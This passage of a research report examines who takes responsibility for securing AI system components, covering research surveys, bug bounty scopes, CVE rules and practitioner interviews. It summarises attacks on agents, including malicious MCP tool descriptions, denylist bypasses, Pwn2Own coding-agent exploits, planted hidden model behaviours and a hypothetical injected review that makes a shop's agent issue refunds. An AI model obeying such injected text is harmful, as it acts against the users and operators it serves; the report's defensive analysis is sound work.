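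To find the undefended cells, Chu sorted the published defences into 15 types and noted which layers and timescales each is meant to cover. Together, the 15 types leave seven of the 28 cells uncovered. According to the survey, three of the seven contain documented attacks: dormant attacks on tool execution, dormant attacks on coordination, and attacks on the ecosystem that take effect in a later session.

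The details of this result are shaky. The survey's table puts papers in six of the seven cells, not three. Some of these may not be attack papers, but the text places work on hidden behaviours in trained models, including a benchmark of eight ways to plant them, in the dormant foundation cell. By that account, at least four undefended cells have documented attacks. Another passage names only four cells as lacking a defence. The broader pattern holds whatever the exact number, because most published defences deal with attacks that take effect within one session.

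A cell without a dagger does not necessarily have a working defence either. Chu calls the coverage an upper bound because it records what each type of defence is supposed to do. None of the ten benchmarks in the survey tests attacks from either of the two slowest classes, so they cannot show whether a defence against those attacks works.

One coding rule may have exaggerated the gap at the bottom right of the table. Chu assigned ambiguous papers to the lower-numbered layer and the faster timescale, which moves them up and to the left. For example, the survey lists a downloaded model with a hidden behaviour as a threat from the ecosystem, but the behaviour is also in the trained model. The survey counts work on such behaviours under "foundation", and the dormant ecosystem cell has no papers.

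The survey also waived its citation threshold for 26 recent papers on thinly covered topics. This had the opposite effect, because the sparse cells contain more papers than they otherwise would. Chu reports that the bottom-right share stayed below 9 per cent under various changes to the assignments. But one person coded all the papers, and nobody measured whether a second coder would agree. The survey does not claim that any cell is accurate to better than one paper, so a difference between 1 paper and 0 isn't meaningful, although a difference between 13 and 1 is.

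For the parts of the shop's chatbot, the choice of rows matters more than the counts. None of the seven layers is defined around the tokeniser, the chat template, the sampler, the serving engine or the output parser. Papers on these parts could only be counted within a broader category, so the table would not show a gap if there were none. The search would also have missed many such papers, because it combined words for agents with words for security, and a study of wrong answers from a serving engine might use neither.

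### Strands that do not cite each other

Even a well-studied part of an AI system can lack a community that takes responsibility for it if the researchers working on it do not read one another's work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) examines 39 papers on what happens when a coding agent's decisions reach the operating system, and sorts them into 17 categories by the mechanism they study. The largest categories are access control and tests of whether agents can escape their restrictions, with six papers each, followed by isolation with five. Eight categories contain only one paper each.

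Rashidi says that papers rarely cite work in other categories. The most specific example involves two kinds of attack. In the first, called "time of check to time of use", a program checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has changed. The shop's harness might confirm that order 4471 qualifies for a refund, wait for the customer to reply, and pay even though somebody has since refunded the order. The second concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call outside tools. An attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description, and the agent's software accepts the description once and never checks it again. Both attacks exploit an old check, so checking again immediately before acting might help against both. According to Rashidi, two papers cover the first attack and four cover the second, and neither group cites the other.

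The strands also don't use each other's tests. None of the isolation or access-control papers compares its method with one from the other category on a shared benchmark, so a developer can't tell which would stop more attacks, or whether she needs both. Another group collected 1,709 real denylists, which are lists of commands an agent may not run, and used a language model to look for ways around them. Between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. None of the isolation or access-control papers tests its defence against these bypasses.

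The evidence for the missing comparisons is stronger than the evidence for the missing citations. Rashidi gives no table of who cites whom, and the published data file records each paper's identity, category, root cause and stage, but not its references. A reader could check the claim about the six papers by hand, but "rarely" across 17 categories remains Rashidi's judgement. With so few papers in so many categories, most pairs have no strong reason to cite each other, and a paper from 2023 cannot cite one from 2026. The same objection about dates applies to the denylist bypasses if the defences came first.

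Even the total of 39 involves judgement. Rashidi counted *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* as one work because they had the same authors and nearly the same description. Counting them separately would have doubled the weight of that group's argument in a category that contains only two papers.

In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller measured separation more systematically. They mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83.1 per cent of the ties stayed inside one of the two camps. How much separation this shows depends on the size of the camps. If one camp has a share p of the researchers and everyone picks co-authors at random, about p² + (1 − p)² of the ties will fall inside a camp. For two equal camps that is 50 per cent, so 83.1 per cent would show strong separation. If one camp had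 nine tenths of the researchers, chance alone would give 82 per cent.

Neither the red-teaming comparison nor the two agent surveys maps co-authorship among AI red-teamers, formal verification researchers, application security specialists and operations engineers. The Software Engineering Institute's comparison covers two of the four groups and counts what their papers report. A co-authorship map would also represent operations engineers poorly, because most of their incident reports stay inside the company. They might work with application security specialists every day without publishing anything together.

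### What venues accept

Counts of published papers show what venues have accepted, but they are only indirect evidence of whether venues invite work on a component, because a conference may invite papers on tokenisers and receive none. Chu lists papers on MCP security from DSN, a conference on dependable systems, and from the AI conferences AAAI and ICLR. Venues in more than one field have therefore published work on the connection between agents and outside tools.

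Surveys can also miss work from some venues. Chu automatically accepted relevant papers from a list of leading conferences in security, machine learning, language processing and dependable systems. Up to the end of 2024, papers from elsewhere needed at least 20 citations. The list leaves out MLSys, the main conference on systems for machine learning, and every verification conference. It also leaves out SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that was set up to bring security and machine learning together. A paper on serving engines at MLSys would therefore have faced a stricter test for inclusion than a jailbreak paper at a large AI conference.

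Chu acknowledges that the search excluded talks, where security practitioners often present their work, as well as vendors' advisories and red-team reports. This omission matters most for the harness. In 2026 the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin introduced a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as targets. According to Rashidi, the rules required an attack to work through something the agent would meet in ordinary use, such as a web page or a code repository, and excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary. The rules listed products rather than components, so contestants could attack the harness, the parser or any other part of the agent that an ordinary task would reach.

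Contestants demonstrated real vulnerabilities in all three products. An exploit of a single bug in how Codex handled special characters in its input earned $40,000. Several other attempts on Codex and Claude Code used flaws already reported to the vendor. Independent teams keep finding the same flaws, so people are clearly studying the harness, at least in popular coding agents. The contest gives them a venue for this work, even though few academic papers show it.

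Academic and commercial attention can diverge in other ways. One paper in Rashidi's corpus, a review of dozens of studies and deployed systems, found that academics barely examine the forms of human oversight that companies use, such as setting policies in advance and approving actions as they happen.

### Whether few papers mean a solved problem

A problem may have few papers because researchers have neglected it, because they have already solved it, or because it does no harm. If it has been solved, there should be an established method, and tests should find few failures. If it is harmless, failures should have little effect outside the laboratory.

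Several of the categories with few papers fail these tests. Rashidi found only two papers on whether deployed restrictions hold, and one of them is the study in which most of the denylists were fragile, so that problem is plainly unsolved. Only two papers deal with stale checks. The countermeasures in the first together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12 to 8 per cent of the agent's runs, which leaves two thirds of them in place. Rashidi sees the same pattern in a vulnerability in Claude Code, since fixed, that let a project's code run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

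At the ecosystem layer, Chu placed only three papers in the cell for attacks that act within a session. That cell also includes a harmful case, the Postmark incident, in which a tool server for sending email secretly copied messages to an outsider. A developer who installed it had no reason to be suspicious, because a malicious server can look exactly like a legitimate one to the agent.

The objection is harder to answer for the emptiest cell, dormant attacks through the ecosystem. It has no papers, and the survey does not list it among the cells with documented attacks. Chu describes the whole bottom-right region as containing the most severe threats, partly because they take longest to detect. But they take longest to detect by the definition of the timescales, and an attack that takes a long time to notice may be very harmful or may hardly matter. The cell may be empty because nobody has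 looked, because there is little to find, or because the coding rule moved the relevant papers elsewhere.

None of these counts has a category for tokenisers, chat templates or serving engines, so they can't be used to test the objection for those parts. Some relevant work exists. The study of serving engines by Liu and colleagues, for example, gives little reason to think that engineers have solved the problem. But it covers bugs in general rather than attacks on agents, so a survey limited to agent security would have no reason to include it.

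## What bug bounty and disclosure policies cover

Instead of publishing a paper, someone who finds a flaw in the shop's chatbot can report it to a company or project, if one will accept the report. If nobody accepts or rewards reports of flaws in a part, that part fails one of the three tests for having somebody responsible for it.

A programme's stated scope influences which flaws people find. Bounty hunters earn money only from reports that qualify, so they look where programmes pay. Many policies also promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, known as safe harbour, and a researcher who tests something outside the scope may lose that protection. Companies use bounty prices to direct the search. When Google revised its Android and Chrome bounties in 2026, it aimed them at flaws that automated tools struggle to detect, according to Help Net Security's *Google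 to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. If no programme lists a component or offers a bounty for it, outsiders may not test it, even where the vendor would have accepted a report.

### The policies of 264 vendors

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took product lists in nine AI categories from the market research company Gartner and grouped the products by vendor. The sample includes model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. It leaves out companies that only put a chatbot on their website, so the shop would not be in it. To find each vendor's policy, they searched bounty platforms, the web, the vendor's own site and security.txt files, a standard way for websites to state where to report flaws.

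This produced 168 documents, from which they extracted 422 passages about AI. Two researchers independently coded 100 of the passages and largely agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). One of them coded the rest.

A study of public documents found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, for 96 of 264 vendors (36 per cent). About 40 per cent of vendors ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent took reports under a published policy without paying, and 21 vendors gave only a contact address. Among data science platforms, 68 per cent had no channel, compared with 8 per cent of model providers. Some vendors without a channel may pay for private testing, which the study could not detect.

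Only 48 vendors (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws or AI products. Their policies were fuller in other ways too, with 67 per cent offering safe harbour against 18 per cent of the policies that didn't mention AI. Piao and colleagues found 140 mentions of specific types of AI flaw and recorded whether the vendor accepted each one. These are some of the counts:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
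|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

With numbers this small, one vendor's change of mind can shift a percentage noticeably. The paper's text gives the acceptance rate for hallucination as 17 per cent in one place and 14 per cent, which is one in seven, in another.

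Vendors most often accepted flaws defined by a broken security goal, such as unauthorised access, which were in scope in 29 of 32 mentions. None of the categories is specific to tokenisers, chat templates, samplers or serving engines, but a policy that defines flaws by their effects can still cover faults in these components. For example, if a fault in the serving engine's cache shows one customer another customer's conversation, the finder can report it as unauthorised access to data, which was in scope in all nine mentions. But if the tokeniser garbles an order number, the closest category is factually wrong answers, which most of the vendors that mention it exclude.

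The split of 10 to 12 doesn't show how many vendors would accept a report about an output parser, because "harmful or insecure output" seems to combine offensive replies with insecure output handling, in which an application uses a model's text without checking it enough. One vendor, Glean, lists insecure output handling as in scope.

### Why vendors exclude some flaws

Eight vendors excluded certain AI flaws because the reports showed too little security impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce consistently, four cited low risk, and two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch the problem. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. The phrase in the paper's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which distinguish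 a security vulnerability, where a loophole needs a fix, from an abuse risk, where a useful feature needs protection against large-scale misuse.

These reasons mostly concern the model's behaviour. They don't apply well to an output parser, which is ordinary code that programmers can test repeatedly and patch. But a requirement to show security impact could exclude a parser fault that gives customers wrong answers without helping an attacker.

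Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The "proactive" group has 46 vendors. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain which ones they want. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing. The "restrictive" group has 103 vendors, of which 96 have no channel and seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Nubank, one of the seven, described its exclusion as temporary.

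The largest group is the 115 "silent" vendors, whose policies do not address AI flaws. A silent vendor may still fix such flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, has a policy that doesn't mention them, but it has patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. For 49 of the silent vendors, the platform that hosts their programme has added AI categories to its reporting form, so a researcher can submit an AI report without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.

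Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates for them as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### How the policies changed

Archived versions of the policies contained 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025. The first came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. The next was Asana's acceptance of prompt injection reports, which the paper dates to June 2020 in one passage and March 2020 in another. Both dates are surprisingly early, since prompt injection became widely discussed only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Seven companies made changes in 2023, at least twenty in 2024 and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. More than 57 per cent of all the changes concerned which products and flaws were in scope.

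Piao and colleagues compared the policies with research papers from four security conferences and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Vendors generally acted later than researchers. The first academic attack that extracted a model dates from 2016, but no vendor put such attacks expressly in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. A vendor might have accepted an earlier report under its general rules, so the delay was in written policy and not necessarily in practice.

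The types of incident also differed from the types of flaw that vendors accept reports about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of incidents, but only about 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database depends heavily on news coverage, so it favours newsworthy failures and is likely to miss a serving engine that quietly gives wrong answers. The mismatch is therefore better evidence that harms from content are neglected than that software is.

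### From what a model says to what an agent does

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of model replies. It explained that these are not separate flaws that somebody can fix directly, and that solving them usually takes substantial research. Researchers could report them through another channel, without a reward.

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injections that make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak information, provided they work at least half the time. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, although the company sometimes runs private programmes for particular harms. OpenAI may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they directly harm users and have a definite remedy. That could include a tokeniser fault with serious consequences, but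 a researcher could not count on being paid.

OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams can pass reports to each other, so someone who reports an attack like SpAIware doesn't have to know which team is responsible for it. The arrangement works only within OpenAI, so it doesn't help with a flaw shared between OpenAI and another company.

Google's programme has drawn the boundary in different places. *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* (Crisp and Keller, 2023) set out its rules in detail. A prompt injection was in scope if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account, or if it affected a tool whose responses were used to make decisions about the victim. A jailbreak or a factual error in the researcher's own session was out of scope, as was any incorrect output without a convincing attack or a feasible path to harm.

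In 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated programme, which its *VRP 2025 Year in Review* credits with clearer rules on scope and rewards. SecurityWeek reported that the programme excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues because Google considers rewards the wrong format for handling content problems, though it still encourages people to report them. Read literally, the exclusion would cover the injections that Google accepted in 2023, but Google's reason applies to a model's output and hardly to an attack that changes someone's account.

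Under rules last revised in November 2024, Microsoft offered between $4,000 and $30,000 for flaws in Copilot. The rules normally excluded inaccurate answers, prompt injections that affected only the attacker, flaws in third-party software, and flaws that Microsoft could address by changing the documentation. The last two exclusions matter most for the software around a model, because much of it comes from other suppliers, who can often respond to a complaint about a parser or an engine by adding a warning to the manual.

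Anthropic has gone further than the others in accepting reports about the model itself. According to Piao and colleagues, its policy seeks reports on the safety of Claude, and Anthropic has expanded its bounty to cover the safeguards meant to compensate for the model's weaknesses. A bounty programme can therefore include jailbreaks if the company is willing to judge them.

0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, covers other companies' products. It began in June 2024 by paying for jailbreaks. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) announced that 0DIN would also pay for prompt injections that make an agent leak data, change files or run code. At the same time, 0DIN raised its standard for jailbreaks, which must now work in at least two categories of forbidden content. Eddings explains that a jailbreak limited to one category probably exploits an accident of training that the vendor can patch, whereas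 one that works in several suggests a deeper weakness.

The payments also depend on what an attack does. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $1,000 to $5,000 for unauthorised reading of data, $2,500 to $7,500 for changing it and $5,000 to $15,000 for running code. A finder can be paid without knowing whether the fault lies in the model, the parser or the harness, but the attack has to begin with a prompt injection and work in a listed product. The announcement promised 29 products, while the scope page listed eight in April 2026.

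These rules and the Pwn2Own category for coding agents offer money for flaws in the harness of a popular agent. They give researchers much less reason to examine a part whose flaws do not let an attacker take control of anything.

### The dispute over Ray

Vendors of hosted products run the software themselves, but open-source developers can't control how others install their software, so they have to decide which precautions to leave to the user. Ray, Anyscale's open-source framework for running AI workloads across many computers, shows how much this decision can matter.

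In August 2023 the security company Bishop Fox found that two parts of Ray did not check who was sending them commands. According to Bishop Fox, anyone who could reach them over the network could submit or delete jobs, read sensitive information and run commands on the computers in the cluster. The company advised users not to expose either part to the internet or even to a local network.

Anyscale fixed four other reported flaws but called this one a feature, as TechTarget reported. According to Plushcap's summary of Anyscale's announcement, the company reasoned that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so whoever installs Ray has to keep strangers out. Anyscale agreed that authentication would be useful as an extra layer and planned to add it.

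Attackers widely exploited the flaw regardless of the distinction, according to a later report by the security company Oligo, which named the flaw ShadowRay. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks to September 2023, a month after the discovery. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds analysis to CVE entries, still marks the flaw as disputed. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* includes Anyscale's position that Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. It also includes a note that, from version 2.52.0, users can turn on token authentication, which requires a program to present a secret with each request.

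Someone was responsible for this component, and researchers examined it, reported the flaw and obtained a CVE. But Anyscale and its users lacked an arrangement that worked when users did not follow the manual. Anyscale's policy leaves protection to the user. That is reasonable for an expert who isolates the cluster, but it does not protect users who haven't read the policy, and the successful attacks show that many installations were not isolated.

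### How the CVE programme treats AI flaws

Organisations called CVE numbering authorities decide whether a reported flaw gets a CVE. Many of them are suppliers that number flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's current rules, the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026 and define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. An authority may not grant or refuse a CVE solely because a product uses AI.

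A supplier that is an authority normally gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the programme has to judge the case. Suppliers therefore can't keep a public flaw out of the catalogue just by ignoring it, but they can dispute the entry, as Anyscale did.

The 2026 rules cover insecure default settings in more detail than earlier versions. Authorities should treat a default that allows direct exploitation as a vulnerability, but may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. A new case like Ray's could fall under both provisions. If an authority can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number.

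By contrast, under the CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, AI companies that find flaws in other people's software should not assign a CVE if a flaw is reachable only in an installation that the supplier does not support. This rule is meant to keep theoretical problems out of the catalogue, but it could also exclude flaws that attackers exploit. For example, attackers used exposed installations of Ray that its supplier did not support.

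The CVE rules suit the software around a model better than the model itself. A numbering authority should generally not treat bypassing a detection method known to be imperfect as a vulnerability, so a jailbreak that gets past a content filter would usually not get a CVE number. In October 2025, the CVE Board (2025) discussed draft guidance from its AI working group, which had concluded that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

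*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, had argued for the same boundary. It compares a model to a database that works as designed while a careless application passes it hostile queries. NVIDIA argues that a CVE should help users find and fix a particular weakness, and that an entry for a model's openness to adversarial input would not do this because every model is open to it. The one possible exception is a deliberately poisoned model, since its weights are a specific file that users can identify and remove. NVIDIA also makes frameworks, so the scope it proposed includes its own software.

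This approach has already worked for a prompt injection. A flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code, has a CVE and is classified as unsafe handling of text that goes into a model's prompt. A researcher reported it through GitLab's bug bounty, according to its CIRCL entry.

The rules for assigning CVEs require a security impact, so a fault that never helps an attacker should not get one. For example, the authorities should not assign a CVE if a chat template puts the wrong marker before a customer's message and the replies get worse. The CVE catalogue is meant to cover only vulnerabilities, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told federal agencies in August 2026 that it doesn't contain all of them, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). A lack of CVEs for tokenisers and templates is therefore weak evidence that they work.

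### A flaw in a shared parser

Suppose volunteers maintain an open-source output parser. A company that rents out access to a model runs the parser on its servers, and one of its customers, a shop, has built the same parser into its own agent. A researcher discovers that when the model's reply quotes text shaped like a tool call, the parser treats the quotation as a real call. An attacker could put such text in a product review and trigger a refund whenever the agent quoted the review.

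The volunteers are the obvious people to tell, but they may have no money for a reward. The hosting company might decline to pay if its rules resemble Microsoft's, because the parser is third-party software. The shop may have no reporting channel, like more than a third of the AI vendors in the sample. Piao and colleagues suspect that smaller companies using ready-made AI components have done even less to cover AI in their policies.

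Researchers are more likely to be paid under bounties for agents, but only for attacks on certain targets. OpenAI would consider the attack if it hijacked one of OpenAI's own agents at least half the time, and 0DIN would if it worked in a listed product. Neither would pay for an attack on the shop. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide from a company that hosts bounty programmes, puts insecure output handling in its most severe class, with an example payment of $7,000, but a researcher can be paid only if a client is running a programme. The researcher's best chance of being paid is therefore to find a well-known product that contains the parser and attack that product instead.

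The number of CVEs depends on whose mistake it was. If the parser's code is wrong, the CVE Program requires a single CVE shared by all the products that contain it. If the parser can be used safely and the two companies failed to do so, each known vulnerable product needs its own CVE. The parser's manual could settle which case applies. If it includes an instruction for callers to check every command before acting on it, the volunteers can argue that the parser works as intended and that the hosting company and the shop are at fault. Anyscale made much the same argument about Ray. vLLM's developers could make it too, because vLLM also leaves its callers to handle the tool calls it extracts.

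If the hosting company learns of the flaw first, and both it and the volunteers' project are numbering authorities, the company has to notify the volunteers and let them assign the number. If the project isn't an authority, the rules only recommend that the company make a good-faith effort to tell the volunteers. The company could meet that standard by fixing its own copy and leaving the volunteers a message, even if nobody reads it.

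To repair the flaw, the volunteers have to correct the parser, the hosting company has to install the new version, and the shop has to update its own copy, because the hosting company's update won't protect the shop's agent. The shop also has to know that its agent contains the parser. At a CVE Program forum in July 2026 (CVE Program, 2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component to the products that use it. The CVE Board has discussed a pilot in which suppliers such as Microsoft add their own status to the entry for a component they use. The shop could then learn whether its hosting company is affected, but not whether its own agent is.

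Now suppose the parser sometimes reads one refund request as two, with no attacker involved. The shop loses money, but without a hijacked agent to show, the researcher probably can't get a CVE or a bounty. The report would go into the project's ordinary bug list, and whether anyone fixed it would depend on the volunteers' time.

### The case for a narrow scope

Vendors have good reasons not to pay for everything. Someone has to read each report, reproduce the result, decide whether it is new and find the person who can fix it. A model may respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, and many differently worded prompts may reveal the same weakness. HackerOne therefore suggests a fixed reward for each kind of safety failure, and advises companies to exclude harmless hallucinations so that researchers concentrate on what matters.

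AI has added to the burden by making reports easier to write. Google's programme for open-source software began demanding stronger proof in March 2026 because many AI-generated reports described bugs with little effect on security or imaginary ways to trigger a bug, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Speakers at the CVE Program's forum described maintainers struggling with duplicates, false alarms and very long submissions. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said even finding the right product or engineering team becomes difficult when there are many reports. A small project that promised to investigate every strange output could end up with no time to fix real flaws.

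The argument is convincing for rude replies and for jailbreaks that reveal only what a search engine would. It is weaker for parsers, templates and tokenisers, whose faults are often easy to reproduce and can be fixed in code. A project could accept reports of these faults and keep the number manageable by requiring a short test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards. It would then accept a report of the parser that pays a refund twice, which most security programmes now have no reason to reward.

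## What interviews and job descriptions say about responsibility

Reporting a flaw in the shop's output parser achieves little unless it is somebody's job to fix it. To find out who has such jobs, researchers have interviewed engineers, surveyed security managers and read job descriptions. Most of these researchers asked about the security of an AI system as a whole, so their results are better evidence of whether anyone is responsible for AI security than of whether anyone is responsible for the parser.

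### Interviews before the spread of chatbots

The early studies concern adversarial machine learning, or attacks on the model itself. An attacker might plant bad examples in the training data, alter an input so that the model misclassifies it, or copy the model by sending it many queries. The products in these studies were mostly classifiers and forecasting systems.

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations on behalf of Microsoft. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to the person who secured the infrastructure, who in small organisations could be the same person. All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all of them large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22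 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, but its own table supports the lower figure.)

Many of the security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already passed thorough testing against attacks on models, because large companies published them. Ten organisations rented machine learning as an online service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. An organisation with a competent security team could therefore have nobody checking the model, because the team believed a supplier had done so.

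The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Nobody chose an attack through the supply chain or through a software dependency, the two options closest to a flawed serving engine or parser. Respondents could name only one attack, so this shows that such flaws ranked low, but respondents may still have worried about them. The sample included no start-ups, and ten of the 28 organisations worked in cybersecurity, so organisations in general were probably less prepared.

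*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports 15 interviews at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Four of the 15 people placed responsibility for handling attacks on models with others, such as the client or other teams. Bieringer and colleagues found no such tendency for ordinary threats such as stolen passwords.

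Participants also drew their systems. Eleven presented their project as a sequence of steps, and five showed the model as one part of a larger product. The people building products could thus see the connecting software that most researchers left out, but this did not always help them protect it. When asked to specify a threat, one participant answered that it was "like everywhere".

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of unassigned responsibility. The researchers recruited 21 data scientists and engineers with experience of machine learning in companies through the freelancing site Upwork. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence against it. Only one reported a team dedicated to such attacks, and another said no particular person was responsible for security.

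Some people took on tasks that nobody had been assigned. One engineer, for example, removed private information from a data set without being asked. Others kept to their assigned work and said the responsibility was someone else's, such as the security programmer, the IT staff or the owner of the company. One data scientist said of a possible attack, "If it creates a bug, it's a web development [responsibility]". Under that division, web developers would be responsible for a chatbot's output parser, but they might reasonably consider it part of the AI.

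Mink and colleagues also found that teams were isolated from one another. Data scientists did not know how others had collected their data, and engineers who supplied data did not know what would happen to it. Several people treated data as safe without knowing whether anyone had checked it. A manager who worked on models for a bank said that his group and the information security team had never worked on a project together. This isolation matters because an attack can cross several teams' work. An attacker poisons training data while the company is collecting it, the defence belongs in data cleaning or model training, and the harm appears only in the finished product.

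Some participants did deal with security teams, which inspected their systems and tested the infrastructure for ways in. Only one participant had tested a model for attacks. In those companies the ordinary software had more protection than the model, the opposite of what one would expect if everyone concentrated on the model and forgot its surroundings. That software was also simpler than a chatbot's, with no tool calls to extract and no agent harness. Freelancers may know less than permanent staff about a company's security, so the interviews may understate how much companies were doing.

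In a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners an open question about their most pressing security challenges. The answers mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control and flaws in open-source packages, 35 times and attacks on models 21 times. Fewer than one in five respondents reported knowledge of machine learning, security and the overlap between them. The researchers asked which protective measures an organisation had, but not who was in charge of them, so the survey cannot confirm what Mink and colleagues found about responsibility.

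### Red-teamers and security staff since 2025

By 2025, looking for harmful behaviour in AI models had become part of many people's jobs. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues knew of only one company, Facebook, that had started a red team for AI. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed AI or were closely involved in that work, including employees of technology companies, outside contractors and university researchers.

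Red-teamers were often in a weak position. Eleven participants said red-teaming began after the software was built, and four said it came just before release, when a serious finding would mean expensive rework. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers who were defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant's manager hinted that the defenders ought to win.

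A red team testing a weather-forecasting product got into its back end and paused the sensors that supplied the AI. One of the red-teamers said that the flaw was in the system's architecture, that the defenders couldn't fix it, and that furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. So red-teamers do sometimes look beyond the model, but in this case the organisation had nobody both able and willing to fix the serious fault they found.

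Other teams had a much narrower task. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the model would produce any of them. A test like that would never reveal a parser that issues refunds twice. Ren and colleagues may overstate this focus on content, because they excluded people whose work did not concern harm to users, including two who had tested AI systems in textile factories. Keyword lists may also be more common in China, where the law regulates what chatbots can say.

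The interviews suggest that closer collaboration between teams can have drawbacks. One participant said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the bugs this knowledge suggests, and become less creative. Mink and colleagues had found the opposite problem, people who knew too little about other teams' work. Someone testing the shop's parser would need to know which formats the model was trained to write, but that knowledge might lead them to miss a malformed tool call that the model's developers had never considered.

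Security staff outside red teams also seem more aware of attacks on models than they used to be. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the units that watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. The interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026 with staff from 17 organisations, were about using language models in security work. The researchers deliberately left prompt injection and data poisoning off the list of risks to discuss, but participants kept bringing them up. In 2020, by contrast, one security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Thurner and colleagues accepted only people who had used language models, so their sample is probably better informed than the profession as a whole. Because the participants were users of AI tools,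 the interviews also give no direct evidence about who secures an AI product that a company sells.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence on awareness, and none of its five hypotheses concerns which team is responsible. The industry half is an online survey of 12 professionals. The researchers recruited some of them at a 2023 conference, so the answers may be considerably older than the paper. People with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This would fit the older picture of model builders who leave security to others, but the two results for security have p-values of 0.017 and 0.035. Neither would be significant after the usual correction for the paper's six comparisons, which lowers the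 threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008. The academic half tested hacking exercises for teaching students about poisoned data.

Developers of agents also give responsibility to the model itself. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) observes that cloud services explicitly divide duties between provider and customer, whereas developers of AI products often delegate security to the language model through an ambiguous prompt, or to users who cannot fully judge the risk. The shop would be delegating security to the model if it told its agent never to refund more than 100 but put no such limit in the refund tool. This is the judgement of people who attacked agents, and developers might describe their intentions differently. Siva Kumar and colleagues observed a habit of trusting a supplier to have dealt with the problem. If the testers are right, that habit now extends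 to trusting the supplier's model to deal with it each time.

### Surveys of who is in charge

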